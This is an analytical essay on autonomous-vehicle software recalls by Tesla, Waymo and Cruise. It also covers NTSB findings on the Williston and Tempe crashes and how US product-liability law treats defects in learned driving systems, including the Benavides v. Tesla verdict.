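Tesla's rolling-stop recall is the clearest case of deliberately programmed behaviour. The company's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and turns on city streets while a driver supervises. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because the system let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Engineers had chosen those conditions, so the cars worked as designed but broke traffic law. Tesla could fix this by switching the feature off.

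Cruise had also intended its cars to pull over after a collision, which is sensible after a minor one. But in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her, according to Just Auto's *cruise recalls all cars off the road*. In a statement that Autonomous Vehicle International reprinted, Cruise defined the defect as pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". That definition is nearly circular, and it leaves open whether the requirements lacked a case for a trapped person or the car misjudged what it had hit.

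Several recalls concern wrong predictions of how other vehicles would move. A driving system estimates where those vehicles will be in the next few seconds and plans a path around them. In Waymo's Phoenix case, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A model trained on ordinary traffic might predict that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later another, running the same software, made the same mistake. Cruise blamed its bus crash on "prediction of the unique movements of articulated vehicles", according to The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after its software mispredicted a car's movement in Las Vegas and a Zoox vehicle and the car collided.

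Learned models probably made these predictions, but neither Waymo nor Cruise says so in its report, or says whether the training data lacked similar vehicles. Cruise updated its cars two days after the bus crash and determined that the scenario "would not recur". Two days is a short time to retrain and test a large model, so the engineers may have added a rule instead.

The flood recall looks more like a missing case in the requirements. The car slowed down for the water but did not stop, so its perception worked at least in part. Perhaps nobody had specified when water is too deep to enter, or the car misjudged the depth. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software over how it handled traffic officers' hand signals. A car had stopped for an officer, but when passing traffic hid him, it drove on and collided with another vehicle. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in Tiền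 Phong, reports that the system did not keep following the officer's command while he was out of sight. Engineers could have written down a requirement to do so, although a model that has to learn what to remember could fail in the same way.

The utility pole crash involved two kinds of failure. It required both that the perception system give the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate of the harm a collision would do, and that the map lack a hard road edge between the pole and the lane. Waymo wrote that it was correcting the map so that it "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the old map did not meet them. By that standard, the map malfunctioned, while the perception system may have been working as trained.

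Other reports are too loosely worded to sort. Waymo attributed the gate and chain collisions to how its system detected the barriers "or" how it responded to them, and those 16 collisions may not all have had the same cause. The construction-zone report lists a recognition failure "and/or" a wrong priority. When Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in 2023, it described Full Self-Driving as going straight on from turn-only lanes and entering intersections on a yellow light without due caution, but either behaviour could come from a rule, a map or a model.

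### The school buses

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and by mid-September it had deployed the release widely. According to Waymo, the new software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

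Engineers call this a regression, when a change in one place breaks something that used to work. The feature had not caused this problem before August. The hazard arose when the feature received different predictions and nothing made stopping for a school bus take priority over keeping out of the way.

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. A television station showed the video. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and reasoned that similar incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said at the time, in a statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign were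 not visible, but the recall report doesn't mention visibility.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had committed 19 violations since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Robot Report notes that five of the 19 happened after Waymo told the district it had made updates.

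The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, and on 1 December it received its twentieth citation in Austin, two weeks after it finished the repair (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a district spokesman on both points). The company decided on a recall the next day, after comparing its cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Its safety chief claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updated cars were already better than human drivers at avoiding this.

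The mechanism in the recall report cannot explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least eight of Austin's 20 had another cause or none that Waymo had established. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in that city since May, a period that begins before the August release. Waymo also wrote of "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes done so earlier. If there were several causes, even fully fixing one would have left the others.

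*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. Austin had 19 violations in the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months or so. Even allowing for the holidays, this suggests that the updates helped. In at least one of the later cases, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, a human remote assistant had wrongly told the car that there was no school bus with its signals on.

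In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first school-bus investigation and opened a recall query, like the one on Autopilot, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency wants to establish what caused the later incidents, and it noted that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That finding proves that the remedy was incomplete, but the remedy may still have reduced violations. If it halved the weekly number and the later period was four times as long, there would still be twice as many violations after the fix as before it.

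Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. They depend on a camera on the bus and on somebody reporting the footage, and few school buses run in summer. The first event that Waymo traced to the August release led to no citation.

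### Why retraining is an uncertain repair

A mechanic can test a replacement brake line under pressure, but the engineers who repaired Waymo's software had to show that cars would behave differently in situations that are rare and never quite the same. According to Waymo, its cars no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Engineers could make this change by writing a rule or by retraining a model on examples of stopped buses, and the report doesn't specify which they did.

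A rule is easier to check than a retrained model, but it depends on information from the rest of the system. The rule "Stay stopped while the lights are flashing" has no effect if the car has not detected the lights. Adding a rule also leaves the wrong prediction in place, where it may affect some other manoeuvre. Retraining can improve the prediction itself, but it changes weights that the model also uses in situations unrelated to buses.

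Engineers usually begin by replaying recorded incidents in a simulator with the new software. Suppose they replay the 12 cases that led to citations and the new version stays stopped in all of them. If these were a random sample of future encounters of the same kind, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 22 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that because they designed the repair around these cases. They can simulate thousands more cases by varying the bus's position, the lighting and the traffic, but a simulated bus may lack whatever caused the error on the road.

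Testing on the road takes a long time. Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Suppose there are 3,000 a week, and one ends in a violation. During the 12 days Waymo took to install the hotfix, its whole fleet would have met about 5,100 stopped buses. If none of these encounters led to a violation, the engineers could have been 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about one in 1,700, which does not rule out the old rate of one in 3,000. To show that the rate had fallen by a factor of ten, they would need 90,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 30 weeks, or most of a school year. By then the company would probably have released new software several times.

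A retrained model can also fail less often overall but introduce new failures. In another invented example, engineers test two versions of a model on 100,000 recorded situations. The old version fails in 100 of them and the retrained one in 60. But the retrained version may have corrected 90 of the old failures and added 50 new ones where the fleet used to drive safely. To find these regressions, the engineers have to compare the versions case by case and look for anything the new failures have in common. For instance, a change that makes cars wait longer at school buses could leave one stuck behind a parked bus whose stop arm has jammed.

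Waymo's construction-zone recall is another example of a repair that did not last. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it installed software it described as better at recognising construction zones. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, and three days later three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones.

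California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision. They may not have had the same cause as the spring incidents, but the June software did not keep the cars out of closed lanes.

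Narrowing the operational design domain is the most reliable repair because it doesn't depend on the model. Nobody needs to test how a car handles a closed freeway lane if the car never uses a freeway. A partial restriction is less reliable because somebody has to predict where the hazard will be, and the restriction of 6 November evidently did not cover every place it needed to. For the flood recall, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2026) did not accept these as a complete answer and asked for an amended report describing the remedy.

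### Investigations of Full Self-Driving and of a crash near a school

NHTSA is also investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts 58 reports. Tesla can argue that a supervising driver should have intervened, but the driver may have only a second or two to react when a car waiting at a red light starts moving.

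If NHTSA finds a defect, the repair may be harder than it was for rolling stops in 2022, when Tesla could switch off a feature that its engineers had written. Tesla has since replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks that learn from recordings of human driving. People often roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. To prevent this, engineers have to change the training examples or the objective, or add a rule that overrides the network, because there is no line of code to delete.

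An NHTSA investigation from January 2026 concerns a crash in which Waymo's software may have done exactly what its designers intended. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Even if the car reacted quickly, 17 mph may have been too fast beside a row of parked cars with children nearby, and that speed was a matter of design.

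### Whether "recall" is the right word

The case for treating these recalls as ordinary software updates is fairly strong. In five of the six Waymo recalls in the table, the whole fleet already had the new software when the company filed its report. The gate and chain recall came more than four months after the update. Waymo (2024) described its first recall as a report on software its fleet had previously used. No car went to a workshop and no owner received a letter, because Waymo owns the cars. Counting recalls can also make a company that reports minor collisions look less safe than one that fixes their causes without reporting them. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo has said that it would welcome further talks about recall procedures for software that companies can keep updating.

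Defenders of the practice can reply that recall reports add to the public record of defects in learned driving systems. That record has other sources, since companies must report many crashes to NHTSA, police issue citations, and in the school-bus case, cameras on the buses revealed the problem before Waymo disclosed it. But no video could have shown that a new prediction method had set off an old feature. The public knows this because Waymo had to describe the defect.

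The stronger argument for recalls is that they create duties. A company that declares a defect must also declare a remedy, and NHTSA can then test whether the remedy worked, as it is doing with the school buses. An update released without a recall comes with no public claim that anyone can check. Examples are the October improvements that Waymo mentioned to ConsumerAffairs and the "other enhancements" that it shipped with the hotfix but did not describe.

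The recall reports, though, are a poor record of learned defects. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for the causal factors, failure mechanisms and failure modes behind the school-bus violations. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each violation, including the paths the car had predicted for other road users. A company that can answer such questions can also fill in the space for the cause on a recall report, stating whether the error came from a rule, a map or a trained model, and which tests the replacement had passed.

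## How accident boards state a cause when no part failed

Companies can leave the cause out of a recall report, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has to state one when it completes an investigation. This is harder when no part of a car's automated driving system had failed, as in the crashes in Williston in 2016 and Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### What "probable cause" means

The NTSB's "probable cause" is a short statement of the events and conditions that the board's members believe best explain an accident. It comes near the end of a report, after the facts, the analysis and a numbered list of findings. The members can also add contributing factors and recommendations.

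The NTSB does not rule on defects or liability. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on the Williston crash, notes that federal law also bars the use of any part of such a report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board can therefore criticise a design without proving that the risk was unreasonable or that a better design was available, but nobody has to act on the criticism.

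The companies involved often take part in the investigation. Tesla was a party to the Williston inquiry, and the board needed its help because only Tesla could retrieve the data the car had recorded.

### Two conclusions about Williston

The NTSB adopted its Williston report in September 2017, almost eight months after NHTSA had closed its investigation without identifying a defect. The agencies largely agreed about the car. The NTSB found no mechanical failure and concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It quoted NHTSA's conclusion about the brake without disputing it.

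But the board also asked why the driver had not been watching the road. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of them. At one point Autopilot kept running for almost six minutes while the car detected no hands on the wheel. He had also used Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for, although the car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data.

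The board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable causes, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor because the design had let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways contrary to Tesla's guidance. Good Morning America quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver".

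These conclusions differ partly because NHTSA mainly judged the brake against the design, while the NTSB considered the design itself a possible cause of the crash. So both agencies could be right on this point.

NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about misuse. NHTSA had accepted that Tesla appeared to have dealt with it, but the NTSB concluded that checking for hands on the wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". NHTSA came close to the NTSB's view six years later, when it had hundreds of crashes to study.

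The NTSB asked Tesla and five other makers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers are paying attention. It did not ask Tesla to train the classifier to recognise crossing lorries. The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying the limits. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method", and the NTSB (2021) complained about this in a letter to the agency.

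### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did and reports no sensor or system failure during the trip.

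| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path that would cross the car's |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary and outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between those two predictions |
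| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. A correct label might have helped, but the engineers had not programmed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

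The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's lane and, one second later, 4.6 metres from it. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the person will reach the lane in about 3.3 seconds. If the label changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle" between the two observations, the software deletes the first position and cannot calculate a speed from the second alone. In Tempe, the sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was moving towards the car's lane.

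By the time the software detected an emergency, little could be done. Uber's engineers had made it wait one second before braking hard because they were worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The engineers had also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking without the one-second wait would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph under that limit, and to 20–25 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash. The seconds lost to relabelling therefore probably mattered more than the wait.

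### How the board divided the cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone, on which she had been streaming a video, distracted her throughout the trip. The board also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

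The software's design is not in that statement, but it is in the numbered findings. The board found that Uber had not adequately managed the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. It also found that the restrictions on emergency braking and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brake had both increased the risk of testing on public roads.

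The board reasoned that experimental software is bound to have limitations, so the danger depends on the company's other protections. This makes sense for a test car with a supervisor, but it means anyone who reads only the probable cause will learn about the phone but not the deleted positions.

The evidence doesn't require the board's ranking of the causes either. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulation, which turned the disabled brake back on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

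Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo also assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the maximum speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy.

If any one of several protections would have prevented a death, asking what would have happened without each failure gives the same answer every time, so it cannot rank the failures. The board therefore made a judgement when it put the operator first among the causes of the Uber crash. Uber had made her distraction more likely by removing the second employee from its cars about five months before the crash and by rarely checking the videos of its operators.

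### Mountain View and the cases since

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. This time the board included the machine's behaviour in the probable cause. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot had steered the car into that area "due to system limitations", and the driver had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot.

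This is more direct than the Tempe statement, but "system limitations" could describe almost any crash of a working system. The phrase does not specify whether the limitation was in the camera, the lane-finding model or the rules for steering when a lane marking is faint.

The board has since begun to investigate robotaxis, including the Waymo case in which a remote assistant gave the car wrong information about a school bus. No one was in the driver's seat, so the probable cause cannot begin with a driver's error. The board will have to explain both the assistant's mistake and why the car's own perception did not override it.

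### What a usable finding contains

A finding that cannot point to a broken part needs five other things:

1. The standard the system missed. In Williston, this was Tesla's own intention that drivers use Autopilot only on certain roads.
2. The input condition, or what ISO 21448 calls the triggering condition. In Tempe, it was a person crossing away from a crosswalk whose label kept changing.
3. The design or training decision that made the system respond badly to that condition, such as the decision to delete earlier positions.
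4. Who could have known of the danger beforehand, and from what evidence.
5. A change that somebody has the power to make and that others can check.

The decision is usually the hardest to establish. Uber's simulation compared the old software with a version that had several changes, so it cannot show which change would have prevented the crash. Engineers could test the deletion rule by replaying the recorded sensor data with only that rule changed.

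NHTSA reported in 2017 that it had found no incident in which Tesla's systems "did not perform as designed". For Williston, one could rewrite that conclusion as follows:

> Autopilot drove at 74 mph on a road with crossing traffic, although Tesla intended it for roads without such traffic. It did not respond when a trailer crossed the car's path. The camera's classifier had learned from pictures of the rears of vehicles. Tesla let drivers switch on automatic steering wherever the lane markings were adequate. Tesla could have known of the danger from the restrictions in its own manual and from published tests in which automatic brakes responded poorly to crossing vehicles. Tesla should prevent drivers from using automatic steering on roads with crossing traffic, and NHTSA should verify that it has done so.

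The rewritten version fits NHTSA's facts without describing the car as defective. It also exposes a weak point in the standard, because Tesla's manual recommended "highways and limited access roads", and board member Christopher Hart remarked that the road at Williston was arguably a highway. "Roads without crossing traffic" is a clearer limit, but Tesla could object that this is not quite the limit given in the manual.

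### The objection from hindsight

After any crash, somebody can write down a requirement that would have prevented it. If a car hits a caravan, for example, they can say its maker should have required it to detect caravans. Every failure can be described as a missing requirement in this way, so we can't tell from such a finding how well the engineers worked.

The fourth element is meant to prevent this, but showing that somebody had thought of the hazard is not enough. Suppose engineers list 500 hazards before a test programme and have time to deal with 50. If one of the remaining 450 causes a crash, investigators will find it on the list and may conclude that the company ignored a known danger. They also have to show that the hazard belonged among the 50. They could give the documents from before the crash to engineers who do not know what happened and ask which hazards they would have dealt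 with.

Uber's failure to plan for pedestrians outside crosswalks would probably pass that test. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber also used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. It had therefore identified the hazard and prepared its operators, but had not prepared its software in the same way.

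In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Among other evidence, he cites an NTSB study of pedestrian deaths, which is weaker support because it appeared six months after the crash.

The objection is stronger against the criticism of emergency braking. Uber had a reason for the one-second wait, since needless hard braking is also dangerous. It later removed the wait and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. The result therefore does not show that removing the wait would have been safe at the higher speed.

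A manufacturer can't dismiss a finding as hindsight when the board made it before the next crash. In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla develop a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla may not have had time to do so before the Mountain View crash six months later. But in March 2019, almost eighteen months after the recommendation, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB again found that the driver had not been supervising the system properly.

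## Alternative designs and the defect test in American courts

Unlike the NTSB, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design usually has to prove that a better design was available. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the product liability part of the Restatement, call this the majority position in American case law. But each state chooses its own test, and that choice can decide a case about a model that worked as trained.

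### Tests that look for something abnormal

Under the Restatement's rules, reprinted in *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), a model working as trained generally has no manufacturing defect, because it matches the version the maker released. A corrupted file would still count as a manufacturing defect. The bug that skipped 4,000 pictures of overturned vehicles might also count, but the claimant would need the maker's training plan to show that the model departed from it.

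Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. The claimant doesn't have to identify the specific defect, but must show that this kind of incident ordinarily results from a defect and that this one did not result solely from other causes, such as damage after the sale. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) treats it as a rule about circumstantial evidence.

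Suppose a self-driving car on an empty, dry motorway at noon suddenly turns into the central barrier. Cars don't ordinarily do that unless something is wrong with them, so a jury could infer a defect even if a replay showed that every intact copy of the model would have made the same turn. Courts mostly use this inference for manufacturing defects, but the Restatement's comments accept that a bad design occasionally causes the same kind of accident. A product's age normally weakens the inference, since an old brake may have failed through wear. A model's weights don't wear out, but updates replace them, so the claimant has to establish which version was running.

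The doctrine helps a claimant much less when the car makes a plausible misjudgement. If the car brakes half a second late for a cyclist who comes out from behind a van, a careful driver might have done the same, and the accident alone doesn't suggest a defect. The overturned caravan is a harder case. Most drivers would be astonished that a car drove into a caravan in daylight, but engineers know that automatic brakes miss some unusual objects. The maker could call such an engineer to testify, and the claimant would probably then have to challenge the design itself.

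### What the alternative would be

CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* quotes Section 2(b), which contains the reasonable alternative design test. For a learned system, the claimant could propose other training data, another objective or threshold, a check that runs while the car drives, or a narrower operational design domain.

The claimant must also show that the alternative design would have prevented or reduced their injury. Lowering the braking threshold to 0.3 would not have helped in the caravan crash, because the classifier scored the caravan at 0.04. Training on more pictures of overturned vehicles might have helped, but retrained models differ from one another. If engineers train ten models with the added pictures and seven brake for the caravan, the claimant meets the usual civil standard of proof, because the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the crash.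 If only four brake, the claimant may lose on this point, even though the missing pictures raised the risk. Increasing the penalty for missed obstacles during training raises the same difficulty.

Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* reports that Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, compares AI cases with litigation over drugs and toxic substances, where courts already deal with causation as a matter of probability. A claimant can avoid much of this uncertainty by proposing a distance sensor or a block on certain roads as the alternative design, because an expert can test either without retraining the system.

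### A cost-benefit example

A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars has a motorway assistant. In an average year, the cars hit 40 obstacles that the classifier missed, and each of these crashes does $500,000 of harm. Needless braking causes another 100 collisions, which do $40,000 of harm each. The total harm is $24 million a year. The table compares four alternatives, with all amounts per year.

| Alternative | Harm avoided | Harm added | Other costs | Net benefit |
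|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | $12.0m (24 missed obstacles) | $20.0m (500 needless-braking collisions) | None | −$8.0m |
| More pictures of overturned vehicles | $5.0m (10 missed obstacles) | $1.4m (10 needless-braking collisions and 2 new serious crashes) | $3.0m for data and training | $0.6m |
| Distance sensor that can trigger braking by itself | $10.0m (20 missed obstacles) | $2.0m (50 needless-braking collisions) | $1.5m for parts | $6.5m |
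| No use at night | $6.8m (12 missed obstacles and 20 needless-braking collisions) | $5.0m (10 serious crashes by unassisted drivers) | $3.0m in lost convenience | −$1.2m |

The lower threshold prevents the most crashes with obstacles, but it is still the worst choice because of the harm from needless braking. Under the Restatement's comments, showing that an alternative design would have prevented the claimant's injury isn't enough if the design would also have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. Those dangers can be hard to keep in view at a trial, because the people whom needless braking would have hurt are not in the courtroom with the person who hit the caravan.

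The distance sensor gives the claimant the best case. The case for more pictures is fragile because the two new serious crashes happen in situations that the old model handled well. Four such crashes would turn the $0.6 million gain into a $0.4 million loss, and usually only the maker has the data to count them. The result for restricting night driving depends on how much the owners' convenience is worth. If their loss counted for nothing, the restriction would have a net gain of $1.8 million. Jurors don't have to convert these effects into dollars, but they do have to weigh them.

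The alternative design must have been feasible when the maker sold the product, so a claimant can't rely on a training method developed two years later. Over-the-air updates complicate this, since each new version is arguably a new distribution with its own date. A maker may also have a better model in testing while its cars still run the old one. In the Gilead case, the California Supreme Court held in 2026 that a drug company was not liable for delaying a safer drug when the plaintiffs did not claim the existing one was defective. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* quotes the court's worry that "hindsight will supplant the manufacturer's contemporaneous judgment". A driver who argues that the old model was defective is making a different claim, and the better model would be useful evidence for it.

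### States that do not insist on an alternative

Some states have refused to require proof of an alternative design. Nevada's highest court called the requirement "fundamentally unfair" to plaintiffs, in an opinion that CALI reprints. It preferred to let plaintiffs offer an alternative as supporting evidence after seeing the maker's documents. In *Tincher*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also declined to adopt the Restatement's product liability rules.

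Many of these states keep the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits the caravan crash, and the claimant doesn't need the training pictures to prove what drivers expect of an emergency brake. But consumers have no settled expectation about how much needless braking to accept for each crash avoided. A maker can also lower expectations with a blunt warning without making the car any safer.

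Henderson and Twerski therefore conclude that consumer expectations cannot work as a stand-alone test of design. Clune (2024) defends the test and argues that jurors can weigh expert evidence. California courts combine the approaches. Since 1978 they have let a claimant either rely on consumer expectations, where everyday experience is a good enough guide, or show that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This matters for learned systems because the party with the training data then has to produce the comparison of risks and benefits.

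### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before trial, and the design and warning claims went to a jury in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, did too little to keep them attentive and misled them about what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

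In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Together, the two compensation awards are Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still found the product defective, much as the *Wheels* court had held that foreseeable carelessness does not excuse a maker.

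The claimants could make this case without explaining the perception model. Their complaints about roads and driver monitoring pointed to two design changes, limiting the roads where the system could operate and monitoring the driver better. An engineer can test both without the training data. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would treat a claim that Tesla trained its classifier on the wrong images.

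Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In its latest brief, from November, Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough to conclude that Autopilot misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

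Business groups supporting Tesla object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If no competitor had a feature in 2019, a jury has some reason to doubt that it was a reasonable alternative, but a whole industry can leave out a cheap precaution. NHTSA later found that Tesla's competitors did more to keep drivers engaged, though that doesn't establish how many already did so in 2019. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in November.

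### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

Cars are undisputedly products, but chatbot makers argue that their software is not. The foundation behind New Jersey's bail formula successfully made the same argument about the formula in *Rodgers*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her design and warning claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product where her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

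Lawyers disagree about how much the order decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court determined that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The order's wording supports the first reading, but the second also has some support because the judge assumed the mother's allegations were true and was deciding only whether the case could continue.

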